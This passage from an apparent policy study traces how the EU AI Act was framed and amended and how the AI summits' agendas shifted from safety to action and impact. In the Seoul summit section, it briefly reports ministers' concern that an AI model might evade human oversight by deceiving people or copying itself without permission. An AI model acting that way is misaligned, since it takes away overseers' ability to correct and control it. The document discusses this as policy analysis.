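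Article 114 explains why the Act is a market law, but it did not require the Commission to treat AI as a product safety issue. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives individuals rights they can enforce against whoever holds their data. The Commission adopted the method the EU already used for toys, lifts and machines. Legislators set broad requirements, and private standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. Before sale, the manufacturer checks its product against the specifications or pays an approved body to do so. National market surveillance authorities can later order a product off the market.

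Legislators banned a few AI practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Most of the obligations concern "high-risk" systems. AI can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component under the existing product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk if it is used in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Providers of chatbots and image generators have lighter disclosure duties, and most other systems have no specific rules.

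*The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) argues that this combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it does not allow for the structural differences between the two legal traditions. It uses three themes from the study of law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence. The pacing problem is the difficulty of writing rules for a technology that changes faster than legislation. The regulatory lens is the way a law's categories direct officials' attention, so that an inspector applying a product law looks for product defects. Path dependence means that institutions tend to continue as they began, which matters when bodies set up to check machinery have to judge discrimination.

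Product safety and fundamental rights law treat risk differently. An engineer can compare two lift door designs by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity. A judge in a rights case asks whether an interference had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it went further than necessary. An unlawful asylum refusal is not offset by correct decisions in other cases. Some privacy harms also build up from many small intrusions, none of them severe on its own.

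Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act contains no individual right of redress, although concern for individual rights was one of the main motives for it. A person can complain to a market surveillance authority and can ask for an explanation of certain decisions, but neither step provides compensation. It is also uncertain whether people can rely directly on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on this question for only four Charter rights. These include non-discrimination, which it said individuals can rely on directly, and workers' right to information and consultation, which it said they cannot.

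There is still a good case for combining product safety rules with rights protection. People normally bring rights claims after the harm, and they have to know that an AI system was involved, which rejected job applicants seldom do. Checks before sale don't depend on a complaint, and they are the responsibility of the company that can change the design. Manufacturers and inspectors already know the procedure, and an order to withdraw a product is a strong sanction. Lewis and colleagues accept that methods for managing risks to rights are less mature than those for health and safety, but argue that the Act gives governments and companies a concrete reason to develop them. They also argue that the Act is better understood for now as a framework for learning than as a complete set of safeguards.

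### Red lines and the consultation

The European Commission sought advice before it chose a legal form for its AI rules. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities, civil society and public bodies to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, and a machine learning specialist from the online retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

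Metzinger gave his side of the dispute over the list, which he had lost, in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He wrote that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked whether the drafters could drop the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether, and the published text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and called the process "ethics washing", but he also judged the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

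Legislators later banned social scoring in the Act, but its military exclusion left autonomous weapons outside it. The group's final guidelines discussed more distant dangers in a short passage, and a footnote recorded that many members thought superintelligence and similar prospects unrealistic. This view prevailed even though the group included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks. Loss of control entered the EU's rules six years after the guidelines, in a code for developers of general-purpose AI.

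Of the guidelines' seven requirements, those on human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency correspond closely to articles that now bind providers of high-risk systems. The requirement on societal and environmental well-being became mainly a subject for voluntary codes. A system's effect on society is much harder to specify than its robustness, which an engineer can document.

Lake's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, found a similar pattern in the Commission's 2020 public consultation. Lake sorted 326 position papers into six coalitions by the beliefs they expressed, then compared each coalition's profile with the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the 2024 Act. Between the two documents, the emphasis moved towards oversight and regulatory design and away from innovation and broad ethical language. Claims about rights survived best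 when drafters could turn them into a prohibition or a procedure. Alignment fell most for the coalitions oriented towards industry and innovation, which counts against the simple explanation that business captured the process.

Lake calls this institutional filtering, in which legislation keeps the beliefs that can become enforceable duties. The comparison shows a correspondence but not who persuaded whom. Some shift towards procedure would have occurred whatever the respondents had written, because a White Paper sets out aims while a regulation allocates duties.

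### Two hearings on bias and data

The European Parliament set up a Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age in June 2020, chaired by the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. It had held 30 hearings by March 2022. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) studied the transcripts of two of these hearings, one on AI and data strategy in September 2021 and one on AI and bias that November. Chiappetta coded 42 statements by members of the Parliament (MEPs) from 3.3 hours of debate.

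Members did not at first treat bias as a central topic, but they gave it a separate hearing because experts raised it. They then discussed specific public systems, including an Austrian algorithm that ranked people by their job prospects and a Dutch one that flagged suspected benefit fraud, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish conservative, said that legislators had to define a "fair" outcome before they could choose a metric for it. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, asked whether a decision based on objective and well-structured data could be discriminatory at all.

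The witnesses were AI scholars, directors of non-governmental organisations and industry representatives. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, asked for affected groups to take part in developing AI, but Chiappetta's description of the panels includes no witness who spoke as an affected person. Chiappetta also found that some members attributed autonomy or even sentience to AI, and warned that party positions shaped members' questions, making them a poor guide to what members privately understood. Both hearings took place after the Commission published its proposal, so they can show how members thought about AI under a product safety bill but not why the bill took that form.

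### Three hours in March 2022

In the Parliament, the committee for the internal market and consumer protection and the committee for civil liberties shared responsibility for the Act. They held a joint public hearing on 21 March 2022. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the official minutes in Swedish, records seven speakers.

| Speaker | Position | Group |
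|---|---|---|
| Catelijne Muller | President of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI | Civil society |
| Max Tegmark | President of the Future of Life Institute | Civil society |
| Andrea Renda | Senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank | Academia |
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley | Academia |
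| Lukas Klingholz | Manager for cloud and AI at Bitkom, a German digital industry association | Industry |
| Sarah Chander | Senior policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups | Civil society |
| Kilian Gross | Head of unit in the Commission's digital department | Government |

Under a product safety frame, one would expect the panel to include suppliers, standards engineers and testing laboratories, as in the border example. Instead, the committees heard one trade association, nobody from a standards body or market surveillance authority, and no affected people. Muller and Renda had both belonged to the Commission's expert group, which suggests that reputation and earlier contact influenced the choice of witnesses. Having only one industry speaker does not mean that industry had little influence, because companies had other ways to reach legislators.

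Tegmark and Russell were well known for their concern about existential risk. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. The two men's presence is evidence that a frame doesn't simply shut out experts from another one, but the product frame may have affected what they asked for.

According to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), the institute's own account of the day, Tegmark asked the Parliament to bring general-purpose AI under Article 15, an ordinary product rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that applied only to high-risk systems. A draft then under discussion would have exempted general-purpose systems because they have no single intended purpose. Tegmark said the exemption would shift liability from the American or Chinese firms that owned such systems to the European companies that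 built them into products. Jones's account of his argument covers future-proofing and liability and does not mention extinction.

The other witnesses reached similar conclusions by different arguments. Muller compared general-purpose AI to a chemical, whose maker remains responsible without knowing every use. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* reports that Muller also referred to REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, and went through the wording of the ban on biometric identification to show what would stay legal. Renda said that the drafters had imagined one system, one type of risk and one user. Russell argued that it made sense to assess accuracy and fairness at the large vendor supplying the system instead of at many smaller European firms.

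The same committees heard Chander and Tegmark on the same afternoon. Chander, speaking for EDRi, asked that every organisation using a high-risk system conduct and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before each use. Her request concerned the organisation using the system and the people affected, while Tegmark's concerned the developer and the properties of a model.

### What became of the two requests

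The Council moved first on general-purpose AI. In May 2022, France, which then chaired its meetings, proposed applying several of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. In December 2022 the governments agreed on a version that left the details to later Commission rules. This was close to what Tegmark had wanted. The French draft came seven weeks after the hearing, but from a different institution, and the timing does not show that the hearing caused it.

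General-purpose AI models were already on the agenda when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the release enlarged the dispute over them. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt. The duties would have covered risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and suggested codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models.

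Under this chapter, all providers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. Article 15 still applies only to high-risk systems. A European company that builds a hiring tool on an American model must therefore ensure that the tool is accurate and robust, though it now has a right to information from the model's developer. Legislators addressed the issue Tegmark had raised but chose a different remedy from the one he requested, and some of the liability stayed with the companies that build on the models.

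Lewis and colleagues treat the late addition as a clear case of the pacing problem. The product safety method starts from a specific use, and the most powerful models are not built for one.

Chander's request also became law in reduced form. The Parliament's 2023 text would have required nearly all users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights and, where possible, to involve representatives of affected groups, though small firms were exempt from the second duty. Article 27 of the final Act limits the assessment duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not normally cover private employers that screen job applicants. The preamble only suggests consulting affected people. Public bodies generally have to place a summary of the assessment in an EU database, which is less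 than the publication EDRi had sought, and police and migration authorities do not have to publish the summary.

### Two ways of checking a high-risk system

A provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lewis and colleagues explain that AI in products already subject to EU safety law goes through that law's certification procedure. Providers of Annex III systems can self-certify, with an exception for remote biometric identification.

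The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, together with the metric, in the instructions for use. The provider of the border screening model could therefore report the 99% figure. But the provider must also examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, which should draw its attention to the ninefold difference between groups. With this requirement, legislators added a concern for rights to a product test, which a pure safety rule would not have included. They did not limit how large a difference a provider may accept.

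Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and accepted, authorities presume that its system complies with the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, covers ten subjects.

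Lewis and colleagues report that most participants in standards work come from large multinational companies, which can afford to keep teams of experienced experts. Small firms, academics and campaign groups struggle to stay involved through years of technical meetings. EU-funded bodies that represent consumers, trade unions and small businesses can attend and comment on the AI standards, but only national standards organisations can vote. JTC 21 may also adopt international standards written by people from all over the world, which further weakens the influence of smaller European participants.

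The rules for writing standards also limit how they treat rights. International bodies do not allow their standards to refer to compliance with a particular region's laws or values, because this might obstruct trade. European standards can include such references only in an annex. On ethical questions, the bodies generally publish only non-binding technical reports. They also sell their standards to cover their costs, so a campaigner may have to buy the document that determines how a provider tests for bias. In Case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and the bodies and the Commission were still negotiating over the consequences in 2025.

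The case for including company experts is that they know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards, so specifications written without them might be impossible to follow. The Commission also checks each standard before it gains legal effect. This guards against obvious capture, but the Commission can judge only the draft it receives.

The fundamental rights impact assessment belongs to the other tradition. The organisation must describe how and for how long it will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they may suffer, and how it will handle human oversight and complaints. One border agency could record the ninefold difference and decide that a second interview is a minor inconvenience, while another could reject the system on the same figures, and both would have completed the assessment. No agreed metric exists for comparing the two decisions, and many lawyers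 would say that none should, because a number would hide the judgement about proportionality.

As a result, auditors can check the provider's test results more easily than an agency's account of the system's effects on people. According to a text on IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, the Commission has planned guidelines with a template for the assessment. A template will make the answers easier to compare, but it will not define how much unequal treatment is too much.

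### General-purpose AI and the search for systemic risk

The legislators could not classify general-purpose AI models by their use, so they decided which ones deserved attention by the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

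A developer can estimate the number of operations used to train a model before training ends, and a regulator can check it without having to decide what counts as dangerous. But this number doesn't measure what the model can do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a rival finds a method that produces the same abilities with half as many. The rival's model, at 8 × 10²⁴, falls below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark scores and number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it poses no systemic risk.

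The definition of systemic risk is broad. The risk must be specific to the most capable models and must significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble mentions accidents and weapons as well as bias and discrimination. Legislators left the procedures to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025 with comments from almost a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in the debate on extreme risks, chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce systemic risks.

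The first draft, in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk:

- attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control over AI
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a set of further risks for companies to consider. Rights groups protested. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, complained to the Commission that the change would make assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary, contrary to what they had agreed.

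The final Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess these for every model covered, although existing benchmarks test for them very unevenly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider fundamental rights when they do. A company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it cannot conclude the same about the four specified risks without testing.

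The legal argument rests on the phrase "specific to". Small and old models also discriminate, and whether they do harm depends largely on where people use them, which the high-risk rules already cover. On this reading, discrimination does not belong with dangers that arise only in the most advanced models. The critics could reply that legislators named fundamental rights in the definition, and that a few very large models now underlie so many products that one model's bias can affect all the products built on it at once. The high-risk rules would not catch a bias that appeared in thousands of minor uses.

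The drafters' choice also fits Haas's account of expert networks. Researchers had already built evaluations for dangerous knowledge, hacking and deception, but had fewer agreed tests for discrimination across a whole economy. Companies also objected to the wider obligations, however, and Meta refused to sign even the final Code, saying it went beyond the Act. The drafters might have shortened the list because they preferred risks that experts can test, because they wanted to satisfy companies, or both, and the successive drafts do not show which.

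Companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it does not provide the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

According to the European Parliament's timeline, CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk system standards and a second deadline that August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Members of the Parliament gave their final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July.

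The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the treaty basis was again Article 114 and that the same two committees handled the file together. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the problem as a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Because the mandate had not changed, this allows a rough comparison of one forum under two emphases, although a new Parliament had taken office in 2024 and European governments had become more anxious about competitiveness.

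| Subject | Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | High-risk rules of the Act | Equivalent rules within machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Providers who declare a system in a sensitive area not to be high-risk | Full entry in the public database | Shorter entry |
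| Rights impact assessment | Separate assessment | Kept, with reference to a data protection assessment where it covers the same points |
| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Providers of high-risk systems only | Other providers and users too, under conditions |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Duty to ensure a sufficient level | Duty to take supporting measures |
| Sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems for producing them, from 2 December 2026 |

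The European Union attributed the new dates to delayed standards, missing guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. These problems make it hard for a company to prove conformity. But the postponement covers all the chapter's main obligations, including the rights assessment in Article 27, and a welfare office does not need a harmonised standard to assess whom its system might harm. Though the lack of a template would justify some delay, the assessment moved to December 2027 mainly because legislators had placed it in the same part of the Act as the product requirements.

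Under a further provision, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, providers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International and other groups, called on the Parliament to reject the amendments. It objected that the Commission had relied on "reality check" discussions with industry and had not properly used the Act's own advisory forum. It also attributed the change for machinery to pressure from the German government and from companies. On substance, it objected that machinery law does not address the monitoring of workers, opaque decisions or bias. The European Union did require the Commission to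 carry the Act's main technical requirements into machinery law, so the loss may be smaller than EDRi feared, but that depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

EDRi got some of what it wanted. The Commission had proposed abolishing the database entry for providers who exempt themselves. The legislators kept the entry, but without the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. They also kept the rights impact assessment despite industry pressure. EDRi warned that organisations might now substitute a data protection assessment, and that such assessments usually concentrate on data security.

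Supporters and opponents of wider access to sensitive data both had arguments based on rights. Under strict conditions, the new rule lets both a border agency and its supplier use data on travellers' origins to look for the ninefold difference. EDRi feared that the exception would make processing sensitive data routine. Privacy and equal treatment are both fundamental rights, and choosing between them would have been difficult under any of the four frames.

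The amendments also added new prohibitions, including a ban on intimate images. EDRi agreed that the harms from sexual images were severe, but said that legislators had rushed the procedure and drafted the ban too broadly. A simplification law can therefore still add a prohibition when a harm becomes visible enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticized the Omnibus from the opposite side, calling it more cosmetic than real and arguing that the demands on high-risk systems remained excessive.

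The chapter on general-purpose AI kept its timetable. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unsigned guide to the changes, says the office can now also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. The bans on social scoring and other practices have applied since February 2025, and most of these bans protect rights. In October 2026 CEN and CENELEC published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The others, including those on data and bias, were still in development.

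## What did the AI summits examine as their theme moved from safety to action and impact?

Treaties limited what the diplomats in Geneva and the legislators in Brussels could discuss. The AI summits have no treaty and no power to make law. Each host government picks the title, writes the agenda, sends the invitations and leads the drafting of a non-binding final statement. The framing of AI risk should therefore have more influence at the summits than in the other forums, but so should the host's interests.

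Four summits have taken place. The comparison below uses the hosts' published lists of guests and signatories where they exist, and counts Türkiye and Armenia as European.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official theme | Safety | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Action | Impact ("People, Planet, Progress") |
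| Guests | 28 governments with the host, 7 international bodies, 46 organisations from academia and civil society, 40 from industry | 20 governments, 3 international bodies, 9 organisations from academia and civil society, 18 from industry | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | Over 20 heads of state, 60 ministers, 500 AI leaders |
| Countries that signed | 28 | 27 | 58 | 88 to 91, including organisations |
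| Signatories by region | Europe 10, Asia and Pacific 8, Americas 4, Africa 3, Middle East 3 | Europe 9, Asia and Pacific 8, Americas 4, Africa 3, Middle East 3 | Europe 34, Asia and Pacific 11, Africa 7, Americas 5, Middle East 1 | Included the United States, China and Britain |
| Agenda | Misuse, sudden advances, loss of control, effects on society | Safety testing; energy, jobs, misinformation and bias | Public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | Skills, inclusion, trusted AI, science, efficiency, access to resources, development |
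| Risks in the final text | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation; more briefly, bias and privacy | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight, environmental footprint | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to reliable information | Mainly goals, such as shared benefits and trustworthy, energy-efficient systems |

### Why Britain chose the frontier

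The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, limited the meeting mainly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day, along with a few specialised systems that might have dangerous abilities. It focused on two dangers: someone might use a model to carry out a biological or cyber attack, or people might lose control of advanced systems. The hosts considered these dangers urgent because companies might soon release far more powerful models. Even the builders could not always predict what such models would do, and by default people who meant harm could get access to them.

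The hosts said they did not want to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation by leaving them out, but thought that national governments and existing international processes, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, could deal with them better. This division of labour is reasonable if the other forums do their part, and the EU was negotiating the AI Act at the time. But a drafting committee at the Council of Europe could not attract as much attention as a prime minister meeting the heads of the largest AI companies.

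The choice also had a political advantage. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, reassured start-ups that it concerned models that only a few companies were building. Critics saw this narrow focus as a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models away from regulation. A model no longer counts as a frontier model once developers build a better one, even if more people use it than before.

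The agenda was somewhat broader than the definition. According to the UK government's programme, the first day had four roundtables on risks. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Four more roundtables were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Bias therefore shared one session with four other large subjects, much as one would expect from Hilgartner and Bosk's account of limited carrying capacity.

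The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) follows the same division. The signatories called human rights, fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" and welcomed others' efforts to address them. They limited their own agenda to frontier risks, for which they promised a shared scientific understanding, evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. The framing affected which harms the governments undertook to measure more than which ones they mentioned.

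### A small meeting and an open letter

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reproduced much of the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They thought it focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules.

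Their examples of present harm included a worker fired by an algorithm, a loan applicant profiled by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by large technology firms. They argued that addressing these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and asked that the people most exposed to harm have an equal seat.

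The hosts had already said in their introduction that a focused discussion required a limit of about 100 participants. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Clifford also cited the small size of Bletchley Park. To hear other views, the government held a roundtable with civil society groups, ran four official events beforehand with partners such as the Royal Society, and answered public questions on social media.

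The UK government's guest list, as of 31 October, only partly supports the complaint, because it included critics of the frontier frame. The AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation were on it, although both had backed the letter. The list also included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

The list included techUK, a trade association for technology companies, but no trade union, and it had no category for people harmed by AI. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The figure of 46 for academia and civil society needs some care because it includes a British government research agency, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on extreme risks.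 The hosts turned many people away because the venue was small, but that does not explain why 40 industry bodies had places and no union did.

An even smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session on testing frontier models and lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It does not list China, which had signed the declaration the day before, or any university or civil society group. The hosts had defined the problem as the behaviour of the most advanced models, so the companies that built those models had most of the relevant knowledge. Haas's theory predicts this link between how a problem is framed and who counts as an expert on it, although the hosts also needed the companies' consent to test anything.

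### A wider agenda in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official priorities. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists nine academic and civil society organisations as participants, down from 46 at Bletchley, and 18 companies and industry associations, down from 40. Industry therefore outnumbered academia and civil society two to one. The list does not include AI Now, Mozilla or the Algorithmic Justice League.

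This happened although the organisers followed the same invitation list as Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The list of participants is an imperfect record, since eight countries that signed the ministers' statement are not on it. The leaders also met online, and only the ministers met in person. Even so, nothing suggests that adding inclusivity to the theme brought in more people from outside government and industry.

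The agenda became broader at Seoul. The UK government's programme gave ministers one session on AI safety and another on energy and environmental threats, labour markets, misinformation and bias. Britain had left the subjects of the second session to other forums when it hosted the Bletchley summit less than seven months earlier.

The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement. The ministers described severe risks in more detail than at Bletchley. They said a model might help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped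 to develop proposals before the French summit.

By contrast, ministers encouraged developers to consider their environmental footprint and welcomed efforts to explore retraining, but they set out no comparable plan to measure energy use or effects on jobs. For dangerous abilities, they could build on tests that researchers had already begun, and putting energy or jobs on the agenda could not create similar research.

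Participation was also uneven. The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration with the EU were the same ten that had joined the Bletchley session on safety testing. China took part in Seoul but signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

### What Paris added and what it dropped

France's preparations were far more open. In a note to other EU governments (Council of the European Union, *AI Action Summit*, 2024), France proposed five topics: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. More than 800 people took part in preparatory groups, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Singh and Verdier, who chaired the governance group, reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations,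 seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. Civil society groups therefore outnumbered companies, the reverse of the balance at Seoul.

According to the Paris summit's final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), founding members launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI to narrow digital divides. Participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study jobs. They said this was the first summit to discuss energy, although energy had been on the ministers' programme in Seoul. The new measures concerned electricity and employment, whereas those at Bletchley and Seoul had concerned what models could do.

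The catastrophic risks almost disappeared. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or take up the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. One passage commends the two earlier summits, notes the voluntary commitments launched there and promises continued work on threats to reliable information.

The harms in the 2023 letter only partly took their place. Jobs became a priority, but the statement contains nothing specific on biometric surveillance, predictive policing or unfair loan decisions. France's note had named bias leading to discrimination, the protection of citizens' rights and malicious use as concerns, yet the statement never uses the words "bias" or "discrimination" and affirms human rights only in general terms. Governments had acknowledged bias more clearly at Bletchley, even though critics thought the framing there would hide it. This complicates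 the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, since removing that talk did not bring most of those harms into the statement.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* attributes the change of tone to President Emmanuel Macron's wish to present AI optimistically, and describes France's interest in attracting investment. Macron's government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Many companies had met the safety commitments they made in Seoul, but none presented its safety framework at the summit. They used the event to show new products. Researchers and campaigners discussed loss of control at side events around the city. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as unions and rights groups had called Bletchley.

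Paris was also more inclusive than Bletchley by number of signatories, but most of the growth was in Europe. Of the 36 countries that signed in Paris but were not original signatories at Bletchley, 26 were European. African signatories rose from three to seven, but their share rose only from 11% to 12%. The summit's location and France's ties to its EU partners are a simpler explanation for the mostly European growth than the summit's theme. Six countries that had signed at Bletchley did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States.

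### Two refusals with different reasons

Britain said it agreed with much of the Paris statement. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. It was still concerned with security, as it had been at Bletchley, even though the governing party had changed in July 2024.

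In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted the government's explanation, saying he found it hard to identify what it disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal because it worried about limits on the industry's energy use and wanted to work closely with the United States. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government denied that it was following the United States.

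The United States gave no official reasons, as the Law Gazette, a British legal newspaper, noted. CSIS reported that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned against excessive regulation and did not object that the hosts had neglected catastrophic risks. The United States apparently objected to how much the statement covered inclusion, while another government had criticized it for covering security too little.

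### New Delhi and the limits of the comparison

India presented its summit as the first in the global south. Its organisers received more than 600 responses from citizens and consulted over 500 organisations, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*. New Kerala's *India's AI Summit 2026* lists the summit's seven themes, or "Chakras", which include human capital, inclusion, science, and access to AI resources. Safety appears in one of them, "Safe and Trusted AI". Safety was the whole theme at Bletchley and one of three priorities in Seoul. In Paris, the nearest equivalent was trust, one of five topics. These headings are a weak guide to how long participants spent on each subject.

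The India summit's final declaration aims to share AI's benefits widely. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. It counted 88 countries and organisations as signatories, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on the Indian government-backed reference site Vikaspedia, later counted 91. The United States and China endorsed the text, and ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Britain did too.

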